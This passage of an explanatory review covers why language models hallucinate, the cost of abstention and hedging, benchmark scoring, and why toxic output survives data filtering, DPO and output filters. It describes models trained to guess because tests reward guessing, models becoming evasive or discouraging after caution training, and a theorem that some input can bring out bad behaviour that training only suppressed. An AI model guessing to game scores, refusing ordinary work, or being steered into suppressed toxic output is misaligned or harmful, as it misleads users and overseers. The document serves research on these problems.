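log₂(1/q).

A model with ten bits for each true statement will therefore be confident about one false statement in 1,024. Each additional bit halves that share.

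A clerk who checks birthdays against a compressed register would have a similar problem. Suppose the register stores five binary digits per person, computed from the date of birth. Five digits allow 32 codes, so about 11 of the 365 dates share each code. For each person, the clerk will confirm the correct date and about ten wrong ones, because they all have the same code. With nine digits, every date can have its own code, and the errors disappear. In Guo and Li's setting, though, there are so many false statements that the memory needed to eliminate errors grows without limit.

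Forgetting some true statements helps, but at a price. Guo and Li also derive the minimum memory for a model that must simply accept or reject each statement. With ten bits per true statement, their formula gives these trade-offs:

| True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10% | About 1 in 3,200 |
| 50% | About 1 in 4 million |

A developer can't obtain the lower rows just by raising the confidence threshold of a model that is optimal under the original penalties. That model assigns the same confidence to the false statements it accepts as to the true ones, so any threshold that excludes the false statements also excludes every true one.

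Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As their theory predicted, the networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. This happened more often when training put more weight on recognising true strings. The match with the theory was not exact, because the confidences were more spread out than predicted. Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pre-trained model, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and separately on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. For both kinds of number, the results came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical memory limit, so pre-training had not removed the trade-off.

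These experiments support Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that a model may invent references because it can see a fact many times without storing it precisely. Even a model with billions of parameters can run short of memory for such facts, because training discourages pure memorisation and the model also needs the same capacity for language and reasoning. But the theorem is about recognising statements, not writing them as a chatbot does, so a false statement that the model would accept might never come up in a conversation.

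### Producing anything new

Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by worsening calibration. But Das and Srivastava prove that, under most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, even a badly calibrated model will almost certainly hallucinate to some extent if it is "innovative", meaning that it gives any probability to a statement outside its training text.

All U unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are true, where K is the largest possible number of facts. Any unseen statement the model can produce is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/U. When K is much smaller than U, a model that can produce even one unseen statement can almost certainly produce a false one.

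Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the model's output that is false is at least

(share that is new) × (1 − K/(δU)).

If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, then with 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. This bound has no term for the amount of training data, so more data helps only if it leads the model to produce fewer new statements.

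This result depends on a narrow definition of truth, in which a statement is a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. It also assumes that no reasoning can make one unseen statement more plausible than another. That assumption fails for arithmetic, where reasoning can favor a correct sum the model has never seen over an incorrect one. Das and Srivastava's experiment is also only weak evidence about factual errors. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed this test closely followed the share that were new, but the test measured whether the text resembled a review, not whether it was true.

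In science, some unseen statements are far more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It adds a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the frontier statements that a model produces, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each candidate has a 10% to 20% chance of being true, the expected ratio is between one discovery for every nine falsehoods and one for every four.

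Uzunoglu and colleagues tested part of this theory by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They counted a discovery when a model exactly reproduced a result from after its knowledge cutoff. In both families of models, training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries. The same feature of the data that predicts false statements about birthdays can therefore also predict useful new ideas. But a wrong candidate is untruthful only if the model asserts it as fact rather than presenting it as a hypothesis to test.

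### Abstaining, looking facts up and collecting more data

Kalai and Vempala write that their bound "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The bound applies to nearly calibrated models, and post-training can move a model away from calibration. A base model imitates text, and people rarely write down what they don't know. Obituaries give dates of birth, for example, but few people publish that they don't know a stranger's birthday. A base model that starts a sentence about someone's birthday will therefore tend to finish it with a date.

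Post-training can teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), small Llama and Qwen3 models that had learned to abstain made fewer false statements, and avoided about seven errors for every correct answer they withheld. Because models can abstain, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, though they argue that it persists after post-training partly because tests reward guessing.

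Looking facts up addresses both missing data and limited memory. A search can find a birthday that was absent from the training text. A database containing only facts from that text can also help, because the model no longer has to store them all in its weights.

In theory, more training data could be enough without either remedy. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, by Suzuki and colleagues, gives conditions under which the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions, every training answer must be acceptable, and there must be enough examples.

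The proof uses a program that memorises answers. Very long questions are rare, so the program can ignore them with little effect. With enough examples, nearly every shorter question that users are likely to ask will have appeared in training, and the program repeats the answer it stored. It returns an empty string for everything else. Das and Srivastava's theorem doesn't apply to this program because it never composes a new answer.

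Suzuki and colleagues intended their theorem as a reply to the diagonal argument. They treat Kalai and Vempala's result as outside their scope, and the two results are compatible. If adding examples eventually covers nearly everything that users ask, few further examples will contain new facts, and the Good–Turing bound will also fall towards zero.

But the number of examples the proof needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case without assuming something about language. They expect real models to need far fewer examples, because real language has structure that models can exploit. That structure helps with spelling and arithmetic, but a model can't learn a stranger's birthday unless it appears in the data.

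## What does a model give up to make fewer false statements?

A model asked for a stranger's birthday it has never seen can either guess or abstain. Abstaining prevents a false statement, but a model can't identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so if it abstains whenever it is uncertain, it also withholds some correct answers. Developers can instead have the model hedge, search the web or reason for longer, all of which have drawbacks.

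### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, guessing an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under this kind of grading, no matter what probability the model assigns to each answer.

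Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for programming. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements. If two models have the same knowledge and only one of them guesses when unsure, the guesser will rank higher on nearly all of these tests. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have a reason to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues doubt that additional hallucination tests can change this while the main rankings reward guessing. Their survey shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how many false statements result from it.

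They propose a different scoring rule. Each question comes with a confidence threshold t, stated in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

With a threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average if it answers, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. A threshold of zero gives ordinary grading, and a threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points.

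Several Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT have already penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold for answering stated in the question, and they want established benchmarks to adopt this practice. Without a stated threshold, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on how heavily errors are penalized, so no imperfect model is best in general. If the threshold is stated, a single model could do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

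AA-Omniscience already comes close to this, since its net score corresponds to t = 0.5, but its instructions don't include that threshold. Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, updated in October 2026, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Calibration and discrimination

To use such a rule, a model needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Calibration alone does not make that estimate useful. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it would answer every question at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75.

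The table compares this model with two others that are also perfectly calibrated. Each would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and each abstains below 75% confidence.

| Confidence | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 90% on half, 30% on the other half | 45 | 5 | 15 | 0.81 |
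| 100% on 60 questions, 0% on 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These models differ in discrimination, which is how well their confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Researchers can obtain a confidence score by asking the model for one or by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Semantic entropy, a common version of the second method, groups the samples by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. If every sample names Canberra as Australia's capital, the entropy is zero, and if half name Canberra and half name Sydney, it is about 0.69. This method is slower and more expensive because the model has to answer the same question many times.

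In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when writing biographies. Both models are several generations old.

### What abstention costs in a simulation

Yona and colleagues estimated how many right answers a model would lose at these levels of discrimination. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions. They chose the distributions to resemble published results for real models, then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss would come from poor discrimination. The simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.71.

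The simulated model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28%, and this share fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95. The table shows these results as answers per 100 questions.

| AUROC | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Wrong share of answers given |
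|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 75 | 0 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 21 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.95 | At least 71 | At most 4 | 5 | Under 7% |

At a threshold of 0.71, the model loses 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. One in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong, because the 5% target is a share of all questions. If only 5% of the answers given could be wrong, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers, based on the same two distributions. The 97% figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions at the highest confidence levels, where a simulation is least likely to resemble a real model.

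### How far Gemini 4 has narrowed the gap

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones, which would make some loss unavoidable. In May 2026 they also argued that most progress on factual questions had come from models knowing more rather than getting better at recognising what they don't know.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Artificial Analysis tested that September, is a strong exception to the second claim. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% correctly and about 40% wrongly, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, which means it gave wrong answers to 15% of the questions it didn't get right, or 7.5%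 of all questions. Wrong answers fell by four fifths while accuracy dropped slightly, so greater knowledge can't explain the improvement.

It is harder to determine how many correct answers Argon loses by abstaining, because the scores don't show which of the skipped questions it would have answered correctly. We can estimate the loss by assuming that Argon could answer as many questions correctly as a model that abstains less often. Argon's accuracy was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 points below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

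The same comparison is possible for Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model that followed in October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% accuracy on the revised questions and an 11% hallucination rate at high reasoning effort, so the model answered about 4.5% of the questions wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which imply an accuracy of about 65%. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, reached 79%.

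| Cautious model | If it knew as much as | Share of right answers withheld | Share of wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, original questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5 of 55 (9%) | 83% |
| Argon, original questions | GPT-6 Astra | 13 of 63 (21%) | 80% |
| Carbon, revised questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 65 (11%) | 87% |
| Carbon, revised questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 21 of 79 (27%) | 79% |

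The simulated model also avoided 80% of its wrong answers, so its losses are comparable with these. On these assumptions, the Gemini 4 models lose roughly a tenth to a quarter of their right answers, against half in the simulation at an AUROC of 0.71. The highest estimate, 27%, is about what the simulation gives at 0.85, the top of the range in the older studies. The other three suggest that the models separate right answers from wrong ones better than that. All four estimates are rough, because the bolder models also abstain sometimes and a cautious model may differ in knowledge from the one it is paired with.

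Neither Gemini model is a counterexample to the conjecture, since both still give wrong answers and probably withhold right ones. But some of Argon's remaining errors may have come from faults in the test. When Artificial Analysis revised the test, it corrected ambiguous or incorrect questions, among other changes, and Argon's wrong answers fell from 7.5% of questions to about 2%.

The next table applies the rule from Kalai and colleagues to the revised questions and shows at which penalties caution improves the score. The scores are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

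| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 58 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67 | 54 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 43 | 44 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −29 | 17 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is far ahead when the penalty for errors is small, the three models are nearly tied at a threshold of 0.75, and Argon is best at 0.9. None of the models had been told these penalties. Fable 5.2 might do much better at 0.9 if its instructions stated the threshold, and the kind of test Kalai and colleagues propose would show whether it can adjust.

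### Hedged answers

A model doesn't have to choose between a flat assertion and silence. If it has a group of answers that are each 60% likely to be right, abstaining on all of them throws away the right 60% along with the rest. It could instead give each answer and add that it is unsure. Yona and colleagues recommend this, on the condition that the wording follows the model's actual confidence in each answer. They call this faithful uncertainty. (The faithfulness here is to the model's internal state, not to a source document.)

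They define the model's confidence in an answer as 1 minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. If a model answers Canberra six times out of ten and Sydney four times, its confidence in Canberra is 0.6. They then estimate how likely a reader would think the answer is to be correct, judging from its wording alone. "The capital is Canberra" sounds nearly certain, which leaves a gap of about 0.4 between the reader's estimate and the model's confidence. "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure" might suggest 0.6, which leaves no gap. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap.

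Attaching the same warning to every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. A chatbot that ends each reply with "I may be wrong 25% of the time" could be perfectly calibrated and still have this problem.

Current models do poorly at matching their words to their confidence. Averaged evenly over all confidence levels, they typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and a model that always sounds certain would score 0.5. But by the same formula, a model that presented every answer as 50% likely to be right would score 0.75, because the average gap between its words and its confidence would be only 0.25. It would beat current models by using the uniform hedging that Yona and colleagues reject, so a high score is not enough without a separate check that the hedges vary with confidence.

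Hedging burdens the user, who has to decide what to do with an uncertain answer. A historian can look up a doubtful date, but a nurse with no time to check a dose may be better off if the model gives none than if it gives a likely one. Many people also prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark a single date or line of code as uncertain without qualifying the whole answer.

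Hedges also don't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. Their definition of hallucination covers only confident errors, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by hedging, without getting more answers right.

Teaching a model to hedge is difficult too. Developers usually do it with example answers, but the right amount of hedging depends on what the model has learned, which changes during training. An example that expresses doubt about a fact the model has since learned trains the model to hedge when it shouldn't. Yona and colleagues also cite growing evidence that post-training makes models more overconfident than their base models.

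### Looking things up

Retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks, so the model doesn't have to abstain or hedge. In tests by Fan and colleagues, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate, but three in ten claims still failed.

Each search delays the answer and adds text that the model has to process. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading ten web pages of 5,000 tokens each costs 40 cents. That is trivial for a legal opinion but not for a free chatbot with a billion users. A developer could save money by having the model search only when it is unsure, but the model would then have to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, just as it must when deciding whether to abstain. Take the calibrated model that is 90% confident on half of its questions and 30% confident on the other half. If it answers 100 questions and searches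 only on the second half, it will look up 15 answers that it already had right and leave 5 confident errors unchecked, so it will still get 5 questions wrong even if every search succeeds.

Yona and colleagues cite studies in which search agents searched far more than they needed to. Tests that grade only the final answer don't reveal this, because a model that searches for everything can score well even if it can't tell which questions it could answer without searching.

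Search results can be wrong, so the model also has to weigh each page against what it learned in training. Always using the page's answer would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and never using it would make the search pointless. Confidence scores that distinguish well between known and unknown facts would help with this decision too.

Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, a test that grades answers as right or wrong still rewards a guess over "I don't know". Search also doesn't help much with errors of calculation, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

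### Longer reasoning

Writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering helps a model with problems that can be worked out, such as counting letters. It can't supply a birthday the model never learned, and it may make a guess look better supported than it is. Yona and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which reasoning raised hallucination rates, and others in which it made models less likely to abstain on questions that have no answer. They attribute this to training that rewards reasoning models for reaching an answer, so the models keep going when they should stop.

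Results from late 2026 are mixed. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort on the revised AA-Omniscience questions. If its accuracy at medium effort is close to the 58% it reaches at high effort, the extra reasoning more than doubles its wrong answers, from about 2% of questions to 4.5%. The extra reasoning may also add right answers, so high effort is not necessarily worse overall.

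Claude Fable 5.2 shows no such increase. Across its three highest effort settings, its accuracy rises from 77% to 78% to 79%, while its wrong answers stay at 12% or 13%. In legal tests by Fan and colleagues, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but not Opus 4.5. The effect evidently depends on the model and the task, so the older warnings do not apply to every reasoning model.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps models express doubt better, even where it adds errors. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than other models. A reasoning model could therefore give more wrong answers than another model and still be more useful to a reader who pays attention to its hedges.

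Fable 5.2's 2-point gain in accuracy takes a lot of time and money. At maximum effort, the model takes nearly four minutes to start its answer. It averages 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. Most of those tasks are much longer than a factual question, so looking up one date would cost far less, but a user might not want to wait four minutes for it.

### Training for caution

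Developers can also change post-training rewards so that they no longer encourage guessing. In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled six answers to each training question to estimate whether a model had the knowledge to answer it and how consistent its answers were. They then trained the model with a reward that depended on both these estimates and whether the answer was right. A second model checked each answer against three Wikipedia passages and corrected it if necessary.

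On two small open models, the method beat the earlier methods it was compared with. One of the models, Llama3-8B, correctly answered 74% of the questions it knew. But it handled only 46% of all questions as intended, answering correctly when it knew the answer and declining when it didn't. That share fell to 34% on questions from a different source, so the caution it had learned transferred only partly.

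In the AA-Omniscience tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave eight or nine fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also about two fewer right ones. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% wrongly, and declined the other 26.6%. Sonnet 4.6 answered about 49% correctly and 35.0% wrongly. This is a good trade unless wrong answers do very little harm. However, Anthropic had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, so the loss of right answers may partly reflect a problem in training.

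A larger model can reduce errors without this sacrifice. Claude Mythos 5 declined only 5.7% of the questions and still gave fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 5, at 20.9%, because it could answer more of them correctly. But when it did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so it could still have declined much more often.

Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to decline obscure questions can also make it evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful with programming and creative writing. They recommend that researchers test for these side effects and compare methods at the same error rate. Otherwise, a method can appear to reduce hallucinations when it has only made the model answer less often.

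Sonnet 5 also became slightly more of a "wet blanket", Anthropic's term for a model whose tone towards users is too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic measured this by having one model conduct about 2,900 simulated investigations of Sonnet 5 and another score the transcripts. Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests about as often as Sonnet 4.6 did, so the change was mainly in tone. Anthropic suggests this may be linked to a fall in sycophancy, which is excessive praise or approval of bad ideas. A model that has learned not to praise a weak business plan may also discourage a sound one. This would be a side effect of training a model to be candid about users' ideas, and there is no evidence that it came from declining more factual questions.

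## Why does toxic output survive data filtering, training and output filters?

A model can avoid giving a wrong birthday by declining to answer when it is uncertain, but this doesn't prevent toxicity, because a model can insult someone using only common words. Developers try to prevent toxic output by cleaning the training data, training the model to favor inoffensive text, and filtering the finished system's inputs and outputs. Each method makes toxic output rarer but leaves some behind, for different reasons.

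### Toxic endings to harmless openings

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how readily early models produced toxic text. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each of four bands of Perspective toxicity scores, and cut each sentence in half. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, then each wrote 25 continuations of every first half, up to 20 tokens long.

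Even with harmless openings, the models had a chance of between 0.44 and 0.60 of producing at least one continuation in 25 that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. With toxic openings, the chance was between 0.82 and 0.90. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, GPT-2's figure of 0.48 for those openings would mean that about one continuation in 40 was toxic.

These harmless openings were not typical, though. Half of the full sentences scored as toxic, but only about 22,000 of their first halves did, so at least a third of the harmless openings must come from sentences that scored as toxic. Some of the openings that led every model to produce toxic text stopped just after a quotation mark or the words "full of". The figure of 0.48 is too high for everyday text, but the models also produced toxic text with no opening at all. Among 100 such texts, the highest toxicity score averaged above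 0.5 for each of the five models.

Gehman and colleagues then tried several remedies on GPT-2. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25.

| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The word filter gave every word on a list of slurs and swear words a probability of zero. This made little difference to toxicity, so most of the toxic output can't have depended on those words. Further training on clean text reduced toxicity much more, which suggested that developers should look at the training data.

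### Cleaning the training data

A base model learns insults from its training text, so the obvious remedy is to delete toxic text before training. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, identifies eight strategies for filtering out harmful text.

No filter catches every toxic document in a training set of billions. If one document in 100 is toxic in a collection of 10 billion, a filter that catches 95% of the toxic ones leaves 5 million. A model can also compose an insult it has never read. "People like you make me sick" contains only words that no developer could remove. In the DeepMind experiment, even the model trained with the strictest filter still wrote text that scored high for toxicity.

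Filtering works better against some kinds of knowledge than against toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The effect lasted through 300 million tokens of further training meant to undo it. They report that filtering appears insufficient to suppress toxic text. They speculate that the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge.

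Deleting all toxic text would make a model worse at useful work, such as recognising abuse for a moderator, discussing propaganda with a historian or translating a threat for a court. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports experiments with models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on data with different amounts of filtering. The models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. Removing the least toxic documents instead gave the best results on every test of identification. Books were the most toxic source examined and also contained some of the best writing, so a strict filter may discard good prose along with the abuse.

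In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with 1 billion parameters on the same clean web text and deliberately added toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. The share from 4chan ranged from zero to 25%.

Li and colleagues expected that adding toxic examples to a model's training data would make its toxicity easier to control. A model represents a concept such as toxicity roughly as a direction in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. If toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, pushing the model away from toxicity damages those as well. In a toy model with four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature overlapped heavily with others, and that the overlap shrank as they added more examples of it.

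One of their treatments, steering, pushes the model in this way by shifting its internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it writes. Another, preference training, teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, one of which, ToxiGen, concerns 13 demographic groups. The last column gives the average prediction penalty on ordinary web text. A higher penalty means more damage to the model.

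| Training data | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
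| 10% from 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean model but generally ended up less toxic. Its advantage was clear on ToxiGen. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage disappeared under heavier steering, where the clean model did slightly better at about the same penalty. The result with preference training is more convincing, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half as high with 4chan in the data and the penalty was nearly the same.

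Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of their training data came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again above that share. Li and colleagues don't expect this figure to hold for other models and recommend finding the best share by experiment. The toxicity scores also come from Perspective, whose errors matter more as true toxicity falls.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) agrees that some toxic content helps a model learn what bad output looks like. It suggests that developers add examples of good behaviour by AI systems, put discussions of bad behaviour in context, and filter out only especially harmful examples.

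Developers can also rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword hateful statements while a second, small model trained on hate speech indicated which words to avoid. They generated several versions of each statement and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with the original meaning. Further training on these versions reduced GPT2-XL's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 0.42 to 0.18. But GPT2-XL had already been trained on ordinary web text, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained only on rewritten text would behave. Such a model would also have fewer examples from which to learn to recognise insults.

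### What preference training leaves behind

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, uses openings with two possible continuations, one of them marked as better. Let r be the factor by which training has multiplied the better continuation's probability, divided by the same factor for the worse one. The penalty that training tries to reduce is

ln(1 + 1/r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Suppose the probability of a polite continuation rises from 2% to 3%, while that of an insult falls from 4% to 1%. Then r is 1.5/0.25 = 6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty drops from 0.69 to 0.61. Making the insult rarer would lower the penalty further, but each halving of its probability gains less than the one before, and the penalty never reaches zero. The insult becomes unlikely without becoming impossible.

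Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what this does inside GPT-2 medium, a small model. The layers they studied contain about 98,000 units called neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's running computation, and the stronger the neuron's response to the text so far, the more of the vector it adds. They picked out the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the model's internal direction for toxicity. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely.

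Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 openings known to draw extremely toxic text from language models, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the model's weights, including the 128 vectors, had hardly changed. Many tiny changes had together made the toxic neurons respond less. Before training, the most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swear word. Afterwards it was "work", and the swear word was third. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they restored the old behaviour.

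Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this explanation incomplete. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. Copying the shifts in four large groups of neurons reproduced the whole reduction in two models and most of it in the other two.

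The correction makes the ability to write toxic text look harder to remove, since a developer can't do it by cutting out a few neurons. After DPO, the four models still had average toxicity scores between 0.19 and 0.25 on the same difficult openings. The scores show that very small changes to the weights can greatly reduce toxic output. They don't indicate how often a current chatbot is toxic, because the models had only one narrow round of training and the openings were unusually provocative.

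### A theorem about remaining tendencies

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some input will bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They score sentences from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. The theorem has three conditions:

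- The weight α is above zero, however small.
- The badly behaved source has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. However much the badly behaved source has already written, its next sentence must still differ, on average and by more than a fixed amount, from what the other source would write.

Some input will then bring the model's average score as close to γ as anyone likes, or below it, so the model will behave almost as if the badly behaved source were writing alone. This is possible because α is the weight before any input, and an input can change it.

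A model can meet these conditions and still have a near-perfect average score. If α is one in a million and the two sources score −1 and +1, the model's average score without any input is 0.999998. The theorem guarantees that a bad input exists, but in its basic form it sets no limit on that input's length. Such inputs could be extremely rare in ordinary use.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Any model can be split in theory into a better and a worse part, but the worse part may not stay distinct over long stretches of text. So the tiny probability that a model gives to every token is not enough for the theorem to apply. Wolf and colleagues found support for some of their assumptions in tests on Meta's LLaMA models. The theorem also doesn't cover a behaviour that training has removed completely, although the work on DPO suggests that preference training rarely removes a behaviour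 completely.

### What a filter can't see

Filters can block toxic text that a model still produces. But in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that in some settings no efficient filter can reliably tell harmful inputs or outputs from harmless ones.

Another limit, which doesn't depend on cryptography, is that the same sentence can be abusive in one context and harmless in another. A chatbot might write "Go back to where you came from" to attack its user, to quote a harasser in a case summary, or to help a victim prepare a statement for a tribunal. A filter that sees only this sentence cannot distinguish these uses. Suppose 30 of 100 outputs that contain it are abuse and 70 are quotation or testimony. Blocking them all gives 70 wrong decisions, and allowing them all gives 30. No filter that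 sees only the sentence will average fewer than 30 errors, however much data its developers have. In general, if a share q of a text's uses are abusive, such a filter will be wrong, on average, in at least the smaller of q and 1 − q of cases.

A filter that reads the whole conversation will make fewer of these mistakes, because the user's request usually shows whether the sentence is a quotation. But the conversation doesn't contain all the context. A user may ask for a cruel message for a character in a play and then send it to a colleague, and whether a reclaimed slur offends depends partly on who reads it.

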